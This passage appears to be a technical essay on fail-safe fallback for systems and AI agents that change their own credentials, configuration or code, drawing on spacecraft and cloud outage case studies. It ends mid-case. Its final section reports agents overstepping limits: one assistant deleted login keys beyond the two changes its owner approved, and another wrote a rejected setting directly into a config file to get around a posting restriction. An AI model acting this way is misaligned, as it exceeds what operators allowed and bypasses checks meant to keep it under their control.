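# Fail-safe fallback for autonomous agents that change their own credentials, configuration or software

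## What a self-modifying operation is and how it can go wrong

A self-modifying operation is a change that a running system makes to the credentials, configuration or software it depends on. Credentials are the secrets a program presents to show other services that it may act. Configuration is the settings the program reads, and software is its code. Ordinary servers and AI agents both change all of these routinely. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often with nobody watching.

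If an agent makes a mistake while changing its own means of access, it may lose the ability to notice the mistake, fix it or tell anyone. Mistakes in other work, such as an error in a spreadsheet, don't carry this risk.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's code. It uses a single access token, a string of characters that a hosting service accepts as proof of the right to act, to do its work, download repaired versions of its own settings, and send alerts to its operators. Company policy requires a new token every few months. The agent requests one, writes it into its settings file, cancels the old one and reloads. The new token does not work, perhaps because it lacks a permission, or perhaps because the agent copied it with a stray line break. The agent's next task fails, and the service also rejects its attempts to download a repair and send an alert. The operators receive no alert, so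 they can't distinguish the failure from a period when the agent has nothing to report.

### Credentials, configuration, software

A credential change leaves the program itself intact. An agent with a bad token still runs and can read its own disk, but it can no longer authenticate to any other service. The agent can't undo all of the damage itself, because part of it is in the records of the service that issued the token. Once that service has cancelled the old token, restoring yesterday's settings file doesn't restore access, because the token in it is no longer valid.

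A configuration change can cut off a system whose token and code are both fine, for example by getting one character wrong in the address of the update server. Such faults can also go unnoticed for a while. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book on building secure and reliable systems, explains that the program that handles remote logins on a server reads its settings from disk when it starts and rereads them only when instructed to. An agent built the same way could write a broken settings file, run for weeks on the old settings in memory, and fail at the next restart, by which time the edit may have been forgotten.

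A software change can disable more than a credential or configuration change, because the new code may include the routines that would have detected the fault and undone it. Joyner and colleagues call components "self-updating" if they process their own updates, such as a package manager that overwrites its own executable and then runs the result, or firmware that writes a new image over itself and forces a reboot. They consider these harder to control than ordinary applications, which the operating system can kill and restart from outside.

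A change of one kind can also cause a change of another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents that install plugins or rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives), and suggests binding an agent's credentials cryptographically to its current prompt, model and tools. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials and force a new authorization. There is a good security reason for this, since whoever approved the agent approved a different configuration. But it also makes every configuration edit a credential change, and the agent then needs a way to request authorization without the credential it has just lost.

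Much writing on AI uses "self-modification" more broadly. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) covers changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, and reports that safety declines with each kind of change. Its one screen-based case is an agent called SEAgent, whose rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. SEAgent still works, although it behaves worse, whereas the agent with the bad token can neither act nor report, even though its behaviour has not changed.

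One option is to forbid self-modification altogether. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in the vendor's list of risks, recommends write-protecting an agent's code and configuration and blocking self-modification while the agent runs. This may be sensible for software that people or other machines can update. It suits credentials less well, because tokens expire and something has to replace them.

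### May it begin, how does it get back, who finds out

Three questions organise the subject, and most of its vocabulary belongs to one of them.

A *safety precondition* is a condition that the system must verify before starting the operation. For example, the agent above should confirm, while the old token still works, that the new one can do all three of its jobs. NASA's software engineering handbook requires checks of this kind before safety-critical commands run. The same rule also requires software to reject out-of-sequence commands where the wrong order could cause a hazard. Cancelling the old token before testing the new one would be an example of a wrong order.

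Joyner and colleagues describe a simple precondition for revoking credentials. Before a server applies a revocation list, a file naming credentials it should stop accepting, it checks the list for its own credentials and rejects the list if it finds them. Every machine therefore rejects a list that revokes all the machines' credentials. An attacker does the most damage by revoking the credentials of half the machines, which leaves the other half available for the repair.

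Some faults appear only when the new version runs. A *canary*, a limited trial run of a new version before it takes over, can reveal them. In *Exo* (2026), a design for agents that edit their own code during a task, a separate guardian tests each candidate version and activates it only if it passes. By default the guardian checks only that the code builds, which is weak evidence that the agent will still be able to log in. The design also allows for a longer check of how the candidate behaves.

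A *fallback* is the move to a safer or earlier condition when a change fails, either to a known-safe state or to a last-known-good copy. A *known-safe state* is a state chosen in advance in which the system does no harm, even if it does little or no work. A *last-known-good copy* is the most recent saved version that a person or a test found to be working. A *rollback* is a fallback that restores an earlier version of whatever the operation changed. A *trial change* is one that the system undoes automatically unless it receives confirmation before a deadline.

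A broken system can't be relied on to recover itself, so designers often assign part of the recovery to something outside it. A *supervisor* is a separate process or device that can restart or restore the system and is not altered by the change. The guardian in *Exo* is a supervisor because it runs independently of the code it replaces. A *watchdog* is a timer that triggers a restart or a fallback unless the system keeps resetting it.

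An agent needs more than a copy of the old file to return to its previous state. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery package might hold: the prior configuration, information on whether stored memory is still compatible with it, the versions of tools and interfaces, and any migration steps. It treats rollback as a procedure that developers should test beforehand. It also warns that some side effects cannot be reversed, and that the system should identify them before it enables the change. Cancelling a token is one such effect, because the issuer will refuse the old token even if the agent restores everything on its own disk.

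Three mechanisms can help others learn of a failure. A *heartbeat* is a regular signal whose absence alerts an outside observer that something may be wrong. It would work well for the agent with the bad token, because the signal stops without the agent having to do anything. An *out-of-band channel* is a communication path that does not depend on the system being changed. A *restart record*, known in some software as a restart sentinel, is a note that a process saves before a restart so that the next process can report what happened.

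A *circular dependency* is a situation in which repairing or reporting a failure requires the very thing that failed. The token example contains two, one for the download and one for the alert, and both are easy to see in a diagram. Others are harder to notice. Joyner and colleagues mention telephone conference lines as an old-fashioned emergency channel, but note that these increasingly run over internet telephony. A team that keeps such a line for network failures could therefore lose it when the network fails.

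### What "fail-safe" can mean

People use "fail-safe" for at least four responses to a fault, and an agent would behave quite differently depending on which one it was built on.

Falling back can mean stopping. NC State's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, distinguishes fail-stop, in which the system shuts down, from fail-safe, in which it moves to a safe mode and then stops. Moving to a safe mode first matters when a fault interrupts a change partway through. An agent that exits after cancelling its old token but before saving the new one has no usable token when it restarts. NASA also requires safety-critical software to come up in a known safe state, both at first startup and at every restart.

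In computer security, "fail-safe" usually means denying access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should grant access only on explicit permission. They reason that a mistake in a mechanism that gives permission tends to end in refusal, which is safe because people will quickly detect it, while a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page containing this argument in *Principles*, a lecture on computer security.

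The "quickly detect" part depends on someone being refused and complaining. The agent with the bad token is refused, but its complaint has to go through the service that is refusing it. The refusal therefore protects the company's data but may go unnoticed for a long time.

Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, challenges a different assumption. He argues that Saltzer and Schroeder took it for granted that the purpose of a system is to use information. Denying a user more access to information does no harm, because she keeps the access she had. But denying control may be dangerous when software controls physical things. He cites heating controllers in Finland that lost their connection and rebooted repeatedly to regain it, until the heating went off. So "deny by default" is safe for an agent that reads documents, but it may not be safe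 for one that runs a boiler.

A third meaning is to keep the last settings. Joyner and colleagues consider what servers that check every certificate against a central database should do when the database is down. Locking everyone out turns one outage into many. Accepting every certificate, which engineers call failing open, invites attack. Even a partial version, in which the database skips its time check when a supporting service is unreachable, could let an attacker jam that service and reuse credentials revoked long ago. They prefer to have each server keep a local copy of the revocation list and use it until newer data arrives. The drawback is that a credential revoked during the outage keeps working on servers that have not received the update.

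The fourth is to continue with reduced function. Google's chapter on resilience, from the same book, advises choosing in advance which features to switch off under strain, and disabling those that are no longer safe. Its example is Gmail's plain mode, which still opens mail but drops the styling and search suggestions. An agent in this mode might finish the tests it can run locally and hold back every change it cannot submit.

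The right choice among these depends partly on what the system controls, as Massacci's heaters show, and partly on whether anyone wants it to fail. For example, *Reliability, security, and AI risk* observes that designers with no adversary in mind make an electronic door lock open when it loses power, so that people can get out. Designers with a burglar in mind may make it stay shut, because a burglar can cut the power. Axis' *Fail safe vs fail secure*, a guide from a security equipment vendor, calls the lock that opens fail-safe and the one that stays shut fail-secure. Locksmiths use "fail-safe" this way, but computer security specialists use it to mean that the system refuses entry.

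A real door can avoid part of the conflict because going in and going out are different acts. According to Axis, a fail-secure door must always have a handle or crash bar on the inside, and most jurisdictions require this by law. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets insiders leave in an emergency. Something similar seems possible for the agent. Its authority to change code could lapse with its token, while a second credential that can only post an alert keeps working. That credential would have to be very narrow, since Joyner and colleagues warn that special accounts that circumvent revocation are attractive targets for attackers.

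### Known-good and known-safe

A "known-good" version is one that somebody has seen run, while "known-safe" means known not to cause harm. A halted agent may be safe but useless. A known-good version that isn't safe causes more trouble, because a version that worked last week can be the wrong one to restore today.

The plainest reason is a flaw that has come to light since. Joyner and colleagues set out two extreme policies for self-updating components. If a component accepts any older version, then a rollback for any reason can bring back a known vulnerability, perhaps one for which working attacks are already in circulation. If it accepts none, a bad update leaves no way back to the version that worked. One of their compromises uses a pair of integers. Each release carries a security version number, which developers raise when they fix a serious flaw. The component separately stores a minimum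 acceptable number, outside any single release, and installs a release only if

$$\text{security version of the release} \;\ge\; \text{stored minimum}.$$

Each release also has a built-in minimum. Whenever the component starts, it raises the stored minimum to the built-in one if that is higher, and it never lowers the stored minimum.

Suppose release 4 contains a vulnerability and has security version 1. Release 5 fixes the vulnerability and has security version 2, but it leaves the minimum at 1 because security fixes can have bugs too and the operators may need to go back. Until release 5 has proved stable, the last-known-good copy is release 4, which its makers deliberately keep available even though they know it is flawed. Release 6 then raises the minimum to 2, so the component rejects release 4 but still accepts release 5. Under this rule, if the newest release is broken and every earlier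 one falls below the minimum, no acceptable copy exists and the component can only fall back to a known-safe state.

A saved copy can also go out of date while unused, for example when its certificates expire. Joyner and colleagues want operators to manage fallback images as carefully as live ones, because a bug in an unused image will otherwise first appear during a recovery.

A rollback can also restore a revoked key, because the agent's old settings file holds the old token. If the operators replaced that token because it had leaked, restoring the file puts a leaked secret back into use. Until a service processes the revocation, it will accept the token from the agent and from whoever stole it. After that, the service will refuse the token and the rollback will achieve nothing.

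*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a related problem with the permissions attached to a copy. Suppose an agent is authorized to spend 100 units and has spent 80. If restoring an identical earlier copy also restores that copy's identity and grant, the agent can spend 100 units again and regains any permission its operators have withdrawn in the meantime. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a rollback as a new generation of the software. The old code may return, but it receives a new sequence number and needs a new authorization decision, and the 80 units stay spent. They prove that old authority cannot return this way, provided, among other things, that every protected action passes through a checkpoint outside the agent's control and that nobody can rewrite the ledger the checkpoint relies on.

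When current evidence is unavailable, the protocol is guaranteed to deny or wait, but the safety result does not cover whether the restored version ever becomes active. That is a sound choice against an agent that might misuse old permissions. However, it leaves the agent with the bad token unable to roll back, because rollback now needs a fresh grant from an authority that the agent could reach only with that token.

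## Case reports from spacecraft, networks and cloud services

In six cases from 2006 to 2025, a change to a system damaged something that the system or its operators needed for the repair. A person entered the change in some cases and a program generated it in others, but none involved an AI agent. The cases are unusually well documented, because the operator or a review board published an account of each.

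### Mars Global Surveyor and safe mode

A spacecraft is often out of contact when something goes wrong, so it must be able to operate without help for a while. *Safe mode* is a stored configuration that the onboard fault-protection software switches to when it detects a serious problem. Typically the craft abandons its planned activities, shuts down nonessential equipment, turns to keep its solar panels lit, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. Safe mode is a very clear example of a known-safe state, but it is safe only if the stored settings are right, and some of those settings may not be used until an emergency.

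On Mars Global Surveyor, an orbiter that had operated for ten years, one of these settings was wrong for five months. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, describes the error and calls safe mode "contingency mode". The orbiter had two redundant control systems, and its operators meant to keep the settings on both identical. In September 2005 they updated the angle at which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, but they updated the two systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but the team decided to correct it after a later readout of the full memory revealed it. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory address.

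This disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the mistake. It also thought somebody should have reviewed the control settings periodically. Another full readout after the correction might have caught the mistake, since the first one had picked up a far smaller discrepancy.

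Nothing happened until 2 November 2006, when the team commanded the arrays to move away from the sun line to control their temperature. With the limits gone, one array drove against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software classed this as a jammed joint and put the craft into contingency mode. The craft then turned to an attitude that exposed one of its two batteries to the sun, and that battery overheated. The power software misread the heat as overcharging and stopped charging the battery, and the other could not carry the full load. Both were probably flat within twelve hours. Meanwhile, the corrupted setting aimed the main antenna away from Earth, although the craft was in the right position to communicate.

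The controllers did get a warning during a 13-minute scheduled contact that day, when the orbiter transmitted numerous alarms about a stuck array drive. But it had already switched to a backup controller, the drive was turning freely, and the data gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no normal signal. The team declared a spacecraft emergency on 4 November. Within the week they learned that some radio science equipment, running on a preset schedule, had recorded a signal from the orbiter hours after the failure that was too weak for the main receivers. Two other Mars orbiters looked for the craft without success, and NASA gave up on 28 January 2007.

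The craft entered the fallback mode its designers had chosen, but the mistaken write that triggered the fallback had also damaged it. If the antenna had pointed at Earth, the controllers might have seen the battery heating and turned the craft, although they would have had only a few hours. If only the antenna setting had been wrong, the array would not have hit its stop that day. A safety check on any change therefore has to include whether the change could alter the emergency settings, even by accident. The board's account is a reconstruction, because nobody could examine the orbiter, and NASA describes the bad upload as the "likely" cause.

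### Voyager 2 and the command-loss timer

Voyager 2 had a simpler fallback that did not require any diagnosis. According to *NASA Mission Update* (2023) from NASA JPL, the laboratory that operates the Voyagers, a series of planned commands on 21 July 2023 inadvertently turned the antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. The craft was more than 12.3 billion miles away, and at that distance 2 degrees was enough to stop data in both directions. Controllers noticed because data stopped reaching the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of ground antennas. The update does not explain how the mistake got into the commands or which check should have caught it.

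Engineers had programmed the craft to reset its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, so in the worst case the mission faced 86 days of silence. The team expected the craft to stay on course in the meantime.

The controllers tried to shorten the wait, which the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told the Associated Press was "a long time". According to OPB's *Earth to Voyager* (2023), the team was not very hopeful that a command sent sooner would work. By 1 August the network had combined several antennas and detected the craft's carrier signal. The signal was too faint to carry data, but it confirmed that the craft was still operating. The station in Canberra then sent what NASA JPL called an interstellar "shout", a command to turn the antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers had to wait 37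 hours to learn the result. Data began arriving again on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

The scheduled reset runs on set dates, so it doesn't need a sensor to detect a fault or a message to get through. A bad command can defeat it only by altering the schedule or the information the craft uses to find Earth. The drawback is that some craft can't wait long for a reset. Voyager 2 could coast for three months without harm, but Mars Global Surveyor had about twelve hours.

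Many deep-space craft also carry a *command-loss timer*, a watchdog countdown that restarts whenever the craft receives a valid command from Earth. If it reaches zero, the onboard software treats the silence as evidence of a problem with the craft's own receiver or pointing and works through a stored list of responses, such as switching to a spare receiver, trying another antenna or turning to find Earth. Operators usually set the timer to days or longer so that an ordinary gap between commands won't trigger it. JPL's account of the 2023 incident mentions only the shout and the scheduled reset, not a command-loss timer.

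A command-loss timer expires whether the receiver has failed or the ground station has sent nothing. If controllers forget to send commands for long enough, the spacecraft will start swapping out equipment that works. The timer's responses also depend on stored settings. On Mars Global Surveyor, a response that used the corrupted antenna direction would have pointed the antenna the wrong way again, and a timer of several days would have expired long after the batteries were drained.

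The coding agent with the bad token could have a timer like this that restarts with each authenticated instruction from its operators and restores yesterday's settings when it expires. The timer would let the agent recover from a mistyped server address, but not from a cancelled token. A trial change is similar, but its countdown applies to a single edit.

### Facebook, October 2021

On Earth, engineers can travel to a broken machine, as Facebook's engineers had to on 4 October 2021, though it took them longer than one might expect.

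Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network, the backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool for blocking such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. Little more is publicly known about the failed check. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its blog post.

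The loss of the backbone then set off a fallback that made the outage worse. Facebook runs its own DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers sit in smaller facilities around the world and advertise their location through BGP, the protocol that networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If a DNS server can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its advertisement, because losing contact normally means that its own connection is unhealthy. This rule is sensible when one site is faulty, since users will reach a different site instead. On 4 October all the sites lost contact with the data centres together and withdrew their advertisements, so nobody on the internet could find the DNS servers, although they were still running.

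Each server applied a rule that was safe only if most of the others did not apply it at the same time. A better rule might be for a server to keep advertising if it is the last one left. But a server that has just lost its connection to the backbone may have no reliable way to check this.

The failure was obvious, but engineers had trouble reaching the systems they needed to fix. The normal network route into the data centres was down, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, which is meant for such emergencies, was also down. Facebook doesn't explain why, so it is unclear whether this network had a hidden dependency on the backbone or failed for some other reason.

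Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, but they needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures. The company had designed the buildings to be hard to enter and the hardware inside to be hard to modify, even with physical access. According to the blog post, strong everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

After the backbone was restored, a sudden return of traffic could still have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Engineers raised the load gradually, drawing on what Facebook calls "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills had never simulated the loss of the global backbone. They seem to have prepared the engineers well for turning services back on, but less well for getting access to the machines.

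### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Facebook's engineers had a limited number of buildings to visit, but the CrowdStrike failure affected about 8.5 million Windows computers, each with its own copy of the faulty file. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* attributes that estimate to Microsoft.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of it is a kernel driver, code that runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Between software releases, the company sends out small files of detection rules. It classes these files as configuration data, not code, and at the time it did not roll them out in stages.

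CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the missing value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two more rules, one of which required the sensor to check the 21st value. The sensor read past the end of its list of 20, reached invalid memory and crashed Windows.

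Several checks failed to catch the mistake before it reached customers, each for a different reason. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The company had stress-tested the new rule type with one sample rule and did not repeat the test for each later rule. A program called the Content Validator passed the new rules because it compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields. The sensor did not check that a value existed before trying to read it. Microsoft's certification tests covered each sensor release with the rule files available at the time, so a certified driver could later load a file created after its certification.

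The validator compared the change with a description of the system, and the description was wrong. An agent that checks its new settings file against a list of permitted fields could easily make a similar mistake. Loading the file into a spare copy of the agent would be a better test, because the copy will fail wherever the real agent would. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule in this more direct way and releases rules to successively larger groups of machines.

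The company's analysis describes no fallback on the affected computers. An ordinary fallback inside the driver might not have helped, because the crash report includes a standard Windows notice that a program can't guard against this kind of memory fault with its usual error handling. Many machines went into a loop of crashing and rebooting, because the driver loads before ordinary programs to catch malware that starts early.

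A machine that crashes before it can connect to the network can't download a corrected file. This is probably why so many computers stayed down, but it is an inference from the early loading and the reboot loops, since CrowdStrike's root cause analysis does not discuss how the crashed machines recovered. The pace of the recovery is consistent with a lot of manual work. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the number of Windows sensors online at just over 97% of the earlier level on 24 July, five days after the release, and about 99% on 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so more than 3% of the crashed machines must still have been down on 24 July.

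### DynamoDB, October 2025

CrowdStrike's validator used the wrong information. In the DynamoDB outage, a program checked information that was correct at the time but out of date when the program acted on it.

DynamoDB is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service that many other AWS services depend on. The addresses of its servers change constantly, so AWS updates its DNS records automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) describes the two components that do this. The DNS Planner periodically writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic for each address, and the DNS Enactor applies it. Three Enactors run independently in separate zones so that the work can continue if one fails. AWS gave them as few dependencies as possible so that they could operate during a recovery.

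Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the addresses one by one. The following sequence caused the outage (the plan numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A picks up plan 10, confirms that it is newer than plan 9, and starts work. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 50 and quickly applies it to every address.
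3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and writes plan 10 over plan 50. It passed its check long ago and does not repeat it.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deletes all plans much older than plan 50. One of these is plan 10, which is now in use.

Deleting plan 10 removed every server address behind DynamoDB's main regional name. It also left the records inconsistent, which prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan. Running three Enactors did not help because all three worked on the same records. People had to repair the records by hand.

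Two assumptions failed here: that the newest plan at the start would still be the newest at the end, and that an old plan must be unused. An agent could make both mistakes with its credentials. Suppose two of its processes renew the same access token, and the slower one writes an older token back into the settings file just before the faster one cancels all the old tokens. The agent is then locked out, even though both processes followed their instructions.

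The failure began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had traced it to the DNS records by 12:38 am, but some of their own tools also needed DynamoDB. Temporary measures had repaired the key internal tools by 1:15 am, and the records were complete again by 2:25 am. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40 am. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem that holds account information was blocking legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass this subsystem if it failed to respond, but it responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started.

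Some of what had failed in the meantime stayed down after the records were restored. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a short lease on each one and has to renew it every few minutes. Many leases had expired, and the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out. The engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Later, health checks on AWS's load balancers began to fail because new servers were receiving traffic before their network settings had arrived. The automatic failover then removed healthy capacity until engineers switched it off at 9:36 am. The main event ended at 2:20 pm.

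Some clusters of Redshift, the AWS data warehouse, stayed down far longer. When the credentials on a Redshift machine expire without renewal, an automatic process replaces the machine. This fallback failed because it depended on the service that launches new machines, which the same outage had disabled. Clusters waiting for replacements could not answer queries. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 26 hours after fixing the DNS records.

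AWS responded by turning off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race and add protections against wrong plans.

### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. It had two outages within three weeks, and each began with a configuration change that reached machines around the world almost at once.

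One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produces a new list of traits for the model to examine. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC that day. The query then began to return duplicate entries, because its author had assumed that it would see only one set of tables. The software that handles traffic normally used about 60 traits and had a fixed limit of 200. The new list exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the list.

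The timeline in Prince's post puts the first customer errors at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and Cloudflare (2025) posted a first notice on its status page at 11:48. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were rolling the permission change out gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on an old part. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack. Cloudflare hosts its status page entirely outside its own network for this kind of emergency, but the page also went down, by coincidence. Some of the team took this as further evidence of an attacker.

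A short test would have been misleading under these conditions, because an agent that restarts on new settings and works for four minutes could declare success during one of the good intervals.

At 13:05 the team moved two dependent services to an earlier version of the traffic software, which had the same flaw but with milder effects. At 13:37 they began working to restore an earlier copy of the list. They first had to stop the automatic process, which could have replaced the good copy within minutes. Then they inserted the old file by hand and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06.

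Some Cloudflare customers saw error pages, but those on an older version of the software instead received a bot score of zero for every visitor, so sites that had chosen to block bots began to block people too. This kind of failure is harder to notice because the software keeps running and returns a wrong answer.

The repair was slow partly because Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own products. In its plan of 19 December, Cloudflare acknowledged that in both outages its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies had made some internal systems unavailable. Customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel either, because the login page uses Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Only customers who were already logged in or had an API token could still change their settings. Krebs on Security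 (2025) reports that many sites found they could not move away from Cloudflare during the outage. Some did, which kept them available but exposed them to the attacks that Cloudflare had been filtering out.

The access that survived was access somebody already had. An agent's operators could therefore issue an emergency credential and check that it works before a risky change, rather than request one afterwards from a service that may be down.

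The use of a safety feature triggered the second outage, on 5 December (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually rolling out a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, and nobody needed the tool just then, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The kill switch used a different distribution system, which sent changes to all servers within seconds. Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. Because there were none, it returned an error for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

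The fault had been in the code for years. Cloudflare rightly observes that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error, and that its newer software, written in the Rust language, was unaffected. But the November crash had occurred in the Rust version, where the programmer had told the software to stop if loading the file produced an error.

The December change was at least easy to undo. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change. They reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached the whole network within a minute because the fast distribution system that had spread the fault was still working. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, arguing that systems will always behave unexpectedly and operators then need as many ways as possible to adjust them. The argument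 seems right, but it also implies that someone should test a kill switch on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reported that most internal configuration changes now roll out in stages and roll back automatically if the network's health declines. If a service can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one where possible. Otherwise the response depends on the service, and for the bot model it is to let traffic through. Engineers also built backup login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare believes that this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for these two faults, but the company is judging its own repairs, and a drill can't reproduce a dependency that nobody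 has found yet.

### What a single case can establish

One incident is enough to prove that a failure mechanism is real. The November 2006 spacecraft incident showed that a single mistake can both trigger a spacecraft's safe mode and disable it. Facebook's outage showed that a company with an out-of-band network can still lose access to its own machines. Even without numbers, these reports are useful to designers because they show what can happen.

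The reports are weaker evidence about causes. Each main account comes from the organisation that suffered the failure, which knows the most about it but has a reputation to protect and chooses what to disclose. Facebook, for example, never identified the command or the bug. A single case also can't test whether a particular safeguard would have prevented an outage.

These case reports provide no evidence about how often fallbacks fail. Large failures get published reports, whereas fallbacks that work usually go unrecorded. Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year, but this made the news only when the craft had lost contact. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often the operation succeeded, which takes studies that count many failures and changes. According to Cloudflare's report, staff had used the kill switch "on a number of occasions" before it caused an outage.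 Without knowing whether that means five times or five thousand, readers can't tell whether the switch is dangerous or very reliable.

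## Case reports of AI agents that cut themselves off

In 2026 several people who ran AI agents, and in some cases the agents themselves, published accounts of an agent breaking the system it ran on. Most of these agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services such as Telegram and Discord, and to a memory, a scheduler and tools for running commands. One long-running process, the *gateway*, links these parts. If it stops, the agent stops, and the user loses the chat they would have used to ask what was wrong. The agent can usually edit the gateway's settings file and restart the gateway.

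### Changes that went live without a check

On 4 March 2026 an agent called Nex edited the configuration of its own container, the sealed-off environment in which a server runs a program, and then restarted itself. The restart command returned an error and the agent went silent. A separate monitoring program, Uptime Kuma, kept running, and Nex (2026), in *I Took Myself Offline. A Post-Mortem*, reproduces its timeline:

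| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:04 | Down, with every test packet lost |
| 09:05 | Up briefly |
| 09:07 | Down again |
| 09:10 | Heartbeat missing |
| 09:12 | Running again, after a start command from the host machine |

The operator, Martin, started an older copy of the agent on his Mac, and it talked him through the recovery. The copy had no record of that morning's change, but it ran on a different machine, so the failure hadn't affected it. The new setting worked and is still in place. The ordinary restart command could not start the container with that setting, but a direct command from the host could. A check of the setting alone would therefore have passed, and the restart should have been tested before the change was made. The post puts the downtime at three minutes, but the monitor's times add up to about six unless some of its alarms were false.

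On 5 February, an agent tried to switch to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but entered a model name that did not exist. According to jzOcb, in *Config Guard*, the gateway kept crashing and falling back to the older model until a person fixed the setting. jzOcb wrote Config Guard, a tool that checks such edits, and argues that it would have prevented the failure if the agent had used it instead of the gateway's own editing command.

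That is doubtful. The tool's listed checks catch badly formed names, such as one with dots where the provider uses hyphens, but this name had no dots. None of the checks involves querying the provider to see whether a model exists. The tool can also restore the old settings if the gateway doesn't recover within 30 seconds, but this gateway kept recovering on the older model, so it might have passed that test too. Sending one request to the new model before saving its name would have been a better check.

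*My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, an undated, self-published post, describes an assistant that broke remote login on a rented server. The owner asked for a security audit, received seven findings and approved two small changes. Within thirty seconds the assistant had taken seven actions, by the owner's count, including deleting the administrator's login keys and adding a line to a part of the settings file where the login service does not allow it. The assistant then restarted the service, which failed to start. The owner now recommends testing the file before a restart, using a command the service provides, and keeping a second login session open.

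The assistant ran on another machine, so it could still help, but getting back in took two hours. The hosting company provided a console that didn't depend on the login service. The owner had never tried it, and it garbled everything typed into it, which wasted about an hour.

### Faults that came back after a repair

*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, written by an OpenClaw agent, describes an incident in early February. A user asked the agent to post a link in a WhatsApp group, but the agent was working in a Telegram session, and OpenClaw does not let a session on one chat service post to another. After four failed attempts to get around this, the agent found a setting in the documentation that was supposed to lift the restriction. The gateway's editing command twice rejected the setting as invalid, so the agent wrote it directly into the settings file, which skipped the check. It then restarted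 the gateway, which failed to start properly.

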